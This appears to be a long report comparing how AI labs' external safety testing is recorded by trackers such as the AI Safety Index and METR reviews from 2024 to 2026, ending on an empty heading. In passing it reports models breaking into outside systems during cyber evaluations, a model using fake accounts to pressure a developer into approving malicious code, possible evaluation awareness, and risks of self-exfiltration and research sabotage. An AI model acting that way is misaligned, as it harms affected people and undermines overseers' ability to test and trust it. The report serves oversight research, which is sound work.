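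According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then all changed their position within about three months, saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety came to depend on classifiers that block harmful answers and security that prevents theft of the model weights. Testing these safeguards therefore became at least as important as testing the underlying model, and testers now need access to the production system as well as a helpful-only version.

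AI Safety Claims was closer to independent review than to external testing, though Stein-Perlman worked from what labs had published, without their data or logs. *From Claim to Check*, a more systematic review of the same kind, audited 61 claims from 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the material released alongside. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and lack of access to what a checker would need.

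### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two team members scored every indicator separately and settled any disagreements, and the companies could then respond. The average score was about 41. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

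Two of the 100 points concern outside evaluators, and both indicators were new in the 2025 edition. "Pre-deployment risk evaluation" covers whether a company discloses which external entities evaluated the model before release. "External risk evaluation" covers whether it discloses which parties it contracted to evaluate risks.

The detailed criteria, which appear in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), are stricter than those descriptions suggest. To earn the pre-deployment point, a company must name evaluators that are significantly or fully independent of it. It must also disclose the terms, such as who controls publication, and any payment between the parties. In the team's example of a good answer, the developer names METR, explains that METR decides whether and what to publish after showing the developer the results, and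 states that neither paid the other. If a confidentiality agreement covers some of the terms, the company can still earn the point by naming every evaluator and disclosing the remaining terms.

The second point is easier to get. A company needs to give figures for all the parties it contracted to evaluate risks, but those parties need not be independent or have done their work before release.

Anthropic earned the second point but not the first. For Claude 4, it had named Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research, Deloitte, the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and both government AI institutes, but it hadn't disclosed the terms on which they worked.

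OpenAI, Amazon and AI21 Labs had the same result as Anthropic. IBM earned both points. The published totals for the five risk indicators imply that Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to earn the pre-deployment point. The remaining seven, including Google, Meta and xAI, got neither. So none of the eight labs that the AI Safety Index also grades earned the pre-deployment point, although several of them certainly had outside testers.

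These scores measure disclosure, so a company can earn both points by stating that it had no outside evaluators. An admission like Z.ai's, that it had commissioned no external testing, would count in a company's favor. A lab could also forbid its testers to publish anything and still get the pre-deployment point if it disclosed the restriction. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but a high score doesn't show that the testing was good.

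### Promises, management practices and a proposed rubric

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked whether companies kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. Companies also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so each company decides how much that requires. In February 2025, when the promised safety frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component. The central promise was to publish a framework, so a company could fail for reasons unrelated to outside testing.

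UC Berkeley's April 2026 assessment was even broader. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that it compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. The labs followed these practices to varying degrees, and the assessment called for stronger documentation and controls, including for risk assessment and post-deployment management. It probably used Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025) as its standard, though eWeek doesn't name it. eWeek doesn't report on outside testing separately.

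*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a more structured way to grade safety frameworks, with seven criteria, including external scrutiny, and grades from A to F. It does not rank labs. It suggests using surveys, Delphi studies or audits to arrive at a grade. In a survey, experts grade separately. In a Delphi study, they also see the group's anonymous grades and reasons, and can revise their own grades over several rounds. An auditor would examine the evidence more closely, possibly including confidential documents. The AI Safety Index is closest to a survey. Adding a Delphi round would at least show whether its reviewers disagree about the evidence or about how much outside testing should count.

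### One case under six trackers

Suppose a lab gives one contracted tester two weeks with a model before release. The safety filters are off, but the model can still refuse requests. The lab then names the tester and publishes only its own summary, without disclosing the terms or the fee. The lab had made no commitments about outside testing in its safety framework.

In 2024, testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro could turn off the safety filters, and Google itself published high-level results. According to the Google DeepMind entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), testers chose their own methods, and the company's internal experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports.

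| Tracker | What the lab would probably get credit for |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Some credit in Risk Assessment: the second of five levels of access, more than one week of testing and one of the less open forms of publication. Nothing for independent review. |
| SaferAI ratings | Nothing for the test itself, because the ratings cover commitments in the lab's framework. |
| AI Lab Watch | Limited credit for sharing before release with the filters off. The lab would miss the standard on the helpful-only model and freedom to publish, and would get no bonus for fine-tuning. |
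| AI Safety Claims | No score. The site would have examined whether the published results supported the lab's conclusions. |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | One point of two, for disclosing the contracted tester. The lab would miss the pre-deployment point by withholding the terms and the fee. |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Possibly some credit toward the promise of external red-teaming, if the lab had signed the commitments. |

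## What do the 2026 ratings record about each lab's external testing?

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, four of the nine labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) reported that outsiders had tested their flagship model before its release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the Future of Life Institute found no information about any at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The four labs' reports are hard to compare because each left out different details and the institute could not verify what the labs told it.

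### OpenAI

OpenAI gave the most detail. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute lists six organizations, plus unnamed red-teamers who attacked the model's cyber safeguards. Five of them, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, tested the model in their usual fields. The sixth, METR, didn't test GPT-5.5 directly.

In its survey answer, OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and their existing work together on a longer pilot, in which METR regularly assesses the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. METR did get early access to the model. OpenAI also named two testers missing from the institute's list, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which both searched for universal jailbreaks. So seven named organizations tested GPT-5.5 before release, not six. OpenAI wrote that both government institutes had tested biological and chemical capabilities, but the institute's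 list includes only cyber testing for UK AISI.

Testers received early checkpoints (snapshots saved during development) and the final launch candidates. The deepest access was to a helpful-only model or base model without filters, and testers who needed the model's chain of thought could read it. OpenAI also showed UK AISI its prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its internal policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. Testers who know how a safeguard works can attack its weak points directly, so this probably made the safeguard tests much more demanding.

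Apollo found no evidence that the checkpoint it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the older models it used for comparison. How reassuring this is depends on how safe those older models were.

OpenAI controls the publication of pre-release results, but it shows testers its summaries before release so they can correct errors. It also quoted METR as saying that OpenAI's review of an earlier report had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone.

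OpenAI's record is weakest on timing, since outside testers finished only after broad internal use and OpenAI didn't choose the survey's intermediate answer. In the same survey, OpenAI wrote that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model reaches High cyber capability, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might succeed. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so by its own reasoning at least some outside tests should have come earlier. OpenAI does use another model to read its internal coding agents' full conversations and flag suspicious actions, but this is an internal safeguard.

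### Anthropic

In its survey answer about its testers, Anthropic named only UK AISI, for cyber risk, and otherwise referred readers to its system cards and other pages. The Future of Life Institute added alignment as a second area, based on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI received a pre-release checkpoint for open-ended cyber testing and an unreleased checkpoint, which it tested for behavior relevant to misalignment. It ran the alignment tests with and without reasoning and could read the full chain of thought.

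UK AISI's cyber work included a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to the institute's notes, the full attack would take a person more than ten hours, and Opus 4.7 completed about five hours' worth of that work.

UK AISI may publish its findings after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted them, and Anthropic also wrote its own summary. The record doesn't show how long UK AISI had access, whether any payment was made, or whether the tests came before broad internal use. It also doesn't show whether UK AISI had a helpful-only model, though Anthropic used such models in its own tests.

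The record includes no outside tests of biological capabilities, which is a serious gap. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that the model needed strong protections. Its evidence included red-teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and a partnership with the company Dyno Therapeutics. The institute counted all of this as internal testing. The record lists only one outside body, whereas Anthropic named six for Claude 4 a year earlier.

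### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It introduced the list with "including", so there may have been others. The tests covered loss of control, harmful manipulation, and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the company didn't say which tester covered which risk.

Testers could use the model without the filters relevant to their own area. The model could still refuse requests, so this access was more limited than the helpful-only versions that OpenAI and Meta reported. This difference may matter little for loss-of-control tests but matters a lot for biology tests.

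The longest access Google DeepMind gave testers was more than two weeks, as at OpenAI. It set usage limits for each tester individually. It pays its testers and checks their independence before hiring them. It publishes only its own high-level summaries and has the final say over them. In the survey, it didn't select any of the options that would let testers publish for themselves.

Some of the evidence on Google DeepMind concerns an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the older model's longer safety report, so the Future of Life Institute used that report too. The report describes outside tests for risks such as radicalization and for whether a model would sabotage AI research.

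The institute's sheet also contains a small mistake about which version Google tested. It lists Google as having changed the model after its final safety evaluations and described all the changes in its documentation. Google chose that answer but added that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for 3.1 Pro didn't mention them.

### Meta

Meta named eight outside organizations that helped test Muse Spark, more than any other lab named. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and HandshakeAI tested its robustness against jailbreaks. Irregular ran cyber evaluations. Apollo Research examined deceptive alignment, loss of control and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biological risks, though part of that work was helping with threat models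 and experimental design.

Meta gave at least one tester a helpful-only or base model without filters, with higher usage limits than customers had. It did not answer the questions on duration, independence and publication.

The most obvious problem with this list is independence. The survey question covered testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta listed Scale AI first, and it had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Few people would call Scale AI's test results independent, though Meta's stake doesn't make them wrong.

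Meta has the best record on timing, however, because it was the only lab to report that outside tests were complete before broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute overlooked this in its summary, which calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. Meta's answer appears in both the grading sheet and the published survey.

### The five labs with no recorded testing

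Except for Z.ai, these are the labs that didn't answer the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. This was the first time since the Index began that xAI didn't answer. Its system card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testing. Confidential tests may exist at these four labs, but reviewers can't give credit for them.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, three of the five labs, publish the weights of their frontier models, so outsiders can study those models more deeply after release than OpenAI's testers could study GPT-5.5. But a lab can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and the institute found no safeguards against tampering in these releases. Testing before release is therefore more important for these labs.

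### The records side by side

The table leaves out the five labs above.

| | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI; METR had early access only | UK AISI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
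| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cyber, scheming and sandbagging, jailbreaks | Cyber, misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; loss of control; manipulation | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, cyber, biology, deception and loss of control |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Pre-release checkpoints with full chain of thought; filters and refusals not specified | Relevant filters off, but the model could still refuse | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
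| Longest continuous access | More than two weeks | Not stated | More than two weeks | Not stated |
| Payment | Offered to all; some decline | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication of pre-release results | With OpenAI's approval; OpenAI controls its system card | After Anthropic's review and possible redaction | Google's own summaries | Terms not stated; Meta summarized Apollo's findings |
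| Finished before broad internal use? | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The ratings record the labs' bug bounties separately. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through a private program, and participants may disclose little beyond the program's existence and their own participation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty also required participants to keep their findings secret. Google's program is open to almost anyone and lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw, though it expects advance notice. xAI's program excludes model behavior. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta in its summary for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but in its evidence it describes Meta's program as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data.

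### What the reviewers said about independence

The reviewers were dissatisfied even with the leading labs. The Future of Life Institute summarizes their view as being that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, either through an audit of its internal tests or through outside assessment. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", which is accurate for the Opus 4.7 record, since it contains a single name. But the institute's main recommendations to Anthropic don't mention outside testing.

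The institute criticizes only OpenAI and Google DeepMind by name for paying their testers, and they are the only two labs that disclosed doing so. It faults the others more vaguely, for saying little about governance ties and freedom to publish. Meta presumably pays Deloitte for its work too, so the institute is partly penalizing labs for being open. It would be fairer to treat labs that don't answer whether they pay testers at least as harshly as labs that admit they do.

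The general verdict also seems a little harsh on OpenAI, since two of its testers are government institutes that, according to OpenAI, have no financial or governance ties to it. OpenAI's control over pre-release results is a clearer limit on them, and independent funding wouldn't remove it.

A lab's letter grade is a poor guide to its outside testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ in Risk Assessment, although OpenAI had far more outside testers. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of autonomous research, scheming and misalignment, while two reviewers considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest. Meta got a D+ despite naming eight organizations and giving deep access. xAI had no recorded outside testing but got a D-, presumably because it had published some tests of its own. The other labs with no recorded outside testing got an F.

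### The missing reviews of Anthropic's evidence

The Future of Life Institute marked independent review of safety evaluations "Not Mentioned" for all nine labs. But METR had published reviews of three Anthropic risk reports before the June 3 cutoff. A risk report sets out a lab's argument that its models are safe enough, and METR assessed the evidence and the reasoning.

METR published the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on October 28, 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety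 framework. Anthropic released METR's review alongside one by its own staff.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February 11 and a revision Anthropic sent it on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in some places. METR again had the unredacted text.

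The third report was broader. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research, where the worry is that AI speeds up its own development faster than people can manage. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on May 8, METR objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speedup before AI could do all the research by itself. METR also cited its earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

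This comes close to meeting the Index's indicator, so "Not Mentioned" gave the panel a misleading picture of Anthropic. The institute could have included METR's reviews even though it was grading Claude Opus 4.7 and METR's May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It included evidence about Opus 4.6 under human uplift trials, where it noted that Anthropic had run two trials for that model and none for Opus 4.7.

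METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally might start operating without the company's control. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16 and covered the period of internal use, which tests of a single release can miss. According to METR, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions didn't remove anything important to its conclusions.

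### What has happened since the cutoff

METR's work at Anthropic has expanded considerably since June. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR has reviewed the first two sections.

On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

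*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument on October 20. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed it.

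Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good case for independent review, because the reviewers agreed with the lab's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, and their own reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve.

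The three researchers had much less access than Anthropic had just begun giving METR. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on October 15 Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. They also got company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

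The first results came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data.

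Readers can check little of this for themselves. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe which important evidence was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have read the same data differently.

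Outside scrutiny has also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber evaluations. The same partner had built all of the evaluations, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had left some out, and it then found the fourth case.

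While UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both UK AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being evaluated. If the second explanation is right, good results from pre-release tests are less reassuring, whoever runs them.

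OpenAI has continued to use outside testers, including SecureBio and UK AISI for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio had more than twice as long to test that model as it had for GPT-5.5.

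## Are the labs' external testing practices converging?

Convergence could mean that more labs use outside testers, that labs give testers more similar terms, or that the labs' grades get closer together. Across the four editions of the AI Safety Index, the number of labs with outside testers has risen and fallen without a clear trend. The terms that the large American labs give testers have become somewhat more alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have the same letter grade in Risk Assessment, but their lead over the other labs is about the same as it was a year earlier.

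### Which labs use outside testers

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), rated six labs. The table lists the outside testers that the institute recorded for each lab's flagship model in that edition and the three later ones. It uses the current names of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute).

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
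|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CAISI, UK AISI, METR | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo | UK AISI, Apollo | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | Apollo, METR, invited experts | CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | Nine, including CAISI and UK AISI | Five, including CAISI and UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed groups, one of them governmental | Unnamed | Unnamed | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | Unnamed experts in a supporting role | None recorded | None recorded | Eight |
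| xAI | Surge, Scale | None recorded | Unnamed | None recorded |
| Z.ai | A NetEase company | None recorded | A Chinese state academy | None |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

Alibaba Cloud, which joined the Index in December 2025, and Mistral, which joined in July 2026, had no recorded outside testers. Meta's experts in 2024 helped classify risks and focus adversarial tests, so they hardly count as independent testers. Excluding Meta's experts, the number of labs with outside testers went from five of six to three of seven, then to five of eight and four of nine. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had outside testers in all four counts.

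Part of the drop in July 2025 probably came from a stricter definition of external testing. For that edition, the Future of Life Institute counted only testers unaffiliated with the lab and excluded collaborative arrangements. Z.ai had earlier reported working with a NetEase company on dangerous-capability tests. The institute rated the same Z.ai model, GLM-4, in both editions, but it listed no outside testing in the second, and Z.ai's Risk Assessment score fell from 1.55 to 0.35.

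In December 2025, the institute began judging how independent testers were instead of excluding the less independent ones, and xAI and Z.ai reappeared in the count. Both entries relied on survey answers. Six months later, xAI didn't answer the survey, and Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside tests. A lab can join or leave the count just by answering or ignoring the survey, so a change of one or two labs is weak evidence of a trend.

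### How the terms have changed

OpenAI's testing terms have changed the least. For o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it reported that the testers with the best terms had a helpful-only or base model and two to three weeks of continuous access. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. The institute recorded five testing organizations for o3, nine for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.5. The recent drop was smaller than it looks, because two of the nine, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, are missing from the institute's latest list although OpenAI named them in its survey answer. Another of the nine was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Over the same period, OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade went from C to B to C+, a bigger change than its testing terms would suggest.

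Anthropic's overall score has hardly changed since July 2025, but the record of outside tests on its flagship models has become thinner. In 2024, both government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published detailed results. The Future of Life Institute said Anthropic's openness to such tests set a benchmark for the industry. For Claude Opus 4, the two institutes examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber and autonomous capabilities. They were also due to receive a lightly redacted copy of Anthropic's internal capabilities report. Apollo separately tested the model for sabotage and wrote its own results for the system card.

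By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recorded outside tests covered only misalignment, and UK AISI and Apollo ran them. UK AISI was the only recorded outside tester of Opus 4.7, which it tested for both misalignment and cyber capabilities.

Some of this decline may come from the choice of model. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than its Mythos Preview model, and a lab might reasonably save its most extensive outside testing for its most capable system. Anthropic has also expanded METR's reviews of its risk reports, which the Index didn't record. Overall, outside scrutiny of Anthropic has therefore probably not declined as much as its list of testers has.

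Google DeepMind has become more open about who its testers are, but the deepest access it reports giving them has not changed. Testers could turn off the safety filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and that was still the most it reported allowing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longest testing period was three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only two to three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reduction that brought Google in line with OpenAI.

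Meta has changed the most. In both 2025 editions, the institute found no outside testing of Llama 4. For Muse Spark, Meta named eight outside testers and gave at least one of them a helpful-only or base model. Its Risk Assessment grade rose only from D to D+, the grade it had in December 2024.

The labs that dropped out had reported generous terms. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute for the December 2025 edition of the Index, xAI said it had given outside testers a helpful-only or base model for more than five weeks, and all their tests had finished before broad internal use. No lab has reported a longer testing period in the Index, but xAI didn't name any testers, so nobody could ask the testers about it.

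Z.ai reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of China's industry ministry, had tested for "general safety issues" with no usage limits and could publish after release without the company's approval. As reported, these terms were better than OpenAI's in some respects, though the tests may not have covered the severe risks that the Index emphasizes.

The labs still have no shared practice on timing. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal use, whereas Meta's tests of Muse Spark finished before such use.

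### Government testing

Government institutes could make labs' practices more alike, since the same staff could run similar tests on several companies' models. By the time the first edition of the Index came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to share future models with the American institute before release. Google DeepMind had given a government body access to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the Future of Life Institute thought the body was probably the British institute.

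In the later editions, government testing spreads little beyond the first two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's flagship in each of the next three editions. Both tested Claude Opus 4, but only UK AISI appears in the entries for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Neither institute appears among Google DeepMind's or Meta's named testers in July 2026. The only other government body in the series is the Chinese academy that worked with Z.ai.

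These entries cover tests of particular models, so they don't show how many labs now have a standing agreement with either institute. A lab may have an agreement that the system card for its flagship model doesn't mention, or a government may test a model and keep the results private. Google DeepMind also presented its list of testers as incomplete. The record shows regular government testing at two labs but doesn't rule it out at others.

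### The grades

The table gives the letter grades for Risk Assessment and, for the first two editions, the exact scores the institute published. The averages at the bottom use only the letters, converted to grade points, because later editions have no exact domain scores.

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.5) | B | C+ |
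| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.2) | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D (1.0) | D | D+ |
| xAI | F (0) | F (0) | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.55) | F (0.35) | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F (0) | D | F |
| Average of the first three labs | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.30 |
| Average of the other labs shown | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.80 |

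The three leading labs' scores have moved closer together. In July 2025, Anthropic was 0.7 points ahead of Google DeepMind. A year later, all three had a C+, so their scores were within about 0.4 points of each other.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have the same letter grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have risen since July 2025 to match Anthropic, whose grade is the same as it was then. But Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen to Google DeepMind's level since December 2025. This more recent change may have little to do with outside testers. One weakness reviewers criticized in 2026 was that no lab had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people do harmful tasks.

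The gap between the leaders and the other four labs widened after the first edition and has stayed at around 1.75 points since July 2025. Both groups' averages rose in December 2025 and fell again in July 2026. The first edition's gap looks slightly smaller because that edition did not include DeepSeek. Excluding DeepSeek from every edition gives a gap of 1.23 points in the first and 1.67, 1.67 and 1.63 in the next three.

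Small differences between these gaps aren't meaningful, because the institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter. Given that rounding, the July 2026 gap could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.2 points. For July 2025, the exact scores give a gap of 1.83, close to the 1.75 calculated from the letters, which is some evidence that estimates based on letters aren't far off.

The overall scores are more precise but cover much more than testing. Anthropic scored 2.13 in the first edition, then 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the next three. OpenAI went from 1.32 to 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28, and Google DeepMind from 1.55 to 1.76, 2.08 and 2.01. The gap between first and third place shrank from 0.88 in July 2025 to 0.59 in December, then grew slightly to 0.65. This is consistent with the leaders being closer together than a year earlier, mostly because Anthropic's score barely changed while the other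 two rose.

The other four labs converged only briefly. In December 2025 their overall scores were all between 1.02 and 1.17, but by July 2026 they ranged from DeepSeek's 0.47 to Meta's 1.32. The gap between their average and the leaders' average narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25, then widened to 1.49.

### What changes of scale, panel and model do to the comparison

Only the last two editions used the same grading scale for Risk Assessment. In 2024, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. In July 2025, it meant that the lab's approach gave moderate confidence that it would detect dangerous capabilities, with "concerning gaps". Since December 2025, it has meant partial assessments with little external input. Grades generally rose between July and December 2025, but the scale also changed, so it's hard to know how much of the rise reflects better practice.

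Three labs had a flagship with the same name in both 2025 editions, which helps to separate changes in a model's testing from changes in how the institute recorded and graded it:

- Google DeepMind's grade for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from C- to C+. In the first of these editions the lab disclosed almost nothing about its outside testers, while in the second it answered the survey and described their access and working methods. Its grade may have risen partly because reviewers knew more about tests that had already happened.
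- DeepSeek's grade for R1 rose from F to D, although the institute recorded no outside testing either time. Reviewers may have had new evidence on other indicators, but outside testers can't explain the improvement.
- Meta's grade for Llama 4 stayed at D, again with no outside testing recorded.

The panel has also changed every time, with seven, six, eight and then seven members. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on all four panels. In the first edition, as few as four members graded a domain. Replacing one of four graders with someone who grades a full letter lower reduces the average by 0.25, which would move a lab with a score of 2.7 from B- to C+ even if the lab had changed nothing. Outsiders can't correct for this without seeing the individual grades.

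The fairest comparison is therefore between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, although two reviewers left and one joined between them. Of the eight labs in both editions, only Meta's Risk Assessment grade rose. Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and the other six labs' grades fell. A stricter panel or new models with weaker documentation could each explain part of such a broad decline, but the published grades don't show which mattered more.

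### Convergence in what labs promise

SaferAI rates companies' promises rather than their tests, but its method can show convergence more directly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks. If all the frameworks made the same commitments, every company would score at the peer ceiling.

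The median company scored 18%, while the ceiling was 51%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, so even it lacked many provisions that at least one other company had adopted. The differences were largest in risk governance, which includes audits and independent oversight, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The frameworks are closest together in risk analysis and evaluation because they all score poorly there. The median was only 11 points below the ceiling of 28%.

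SaferAI's scores can't be compared directly over time, because its first ratings, in October 2024, covered more than companies' frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index is a rough substitute, because it has followed SaferAI's structure since July 2025. Across the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Anthropic went from C to C+ to B-, OpenAI from C to C+ to C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C+ to C. The three leaders were level in December 2025 but had separated by July 2026, when they drew level at C+ in Risk Assessment. Those Risk Assessment grades could diverge just as quickly.

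The labs have moved together most clearly in weakening their safety promises. The July 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios took the report as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. Pausing is separate from external testing, but a lab that ties one safety promise to its rivals' behavior could do the same with others.

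### A modest common standard?

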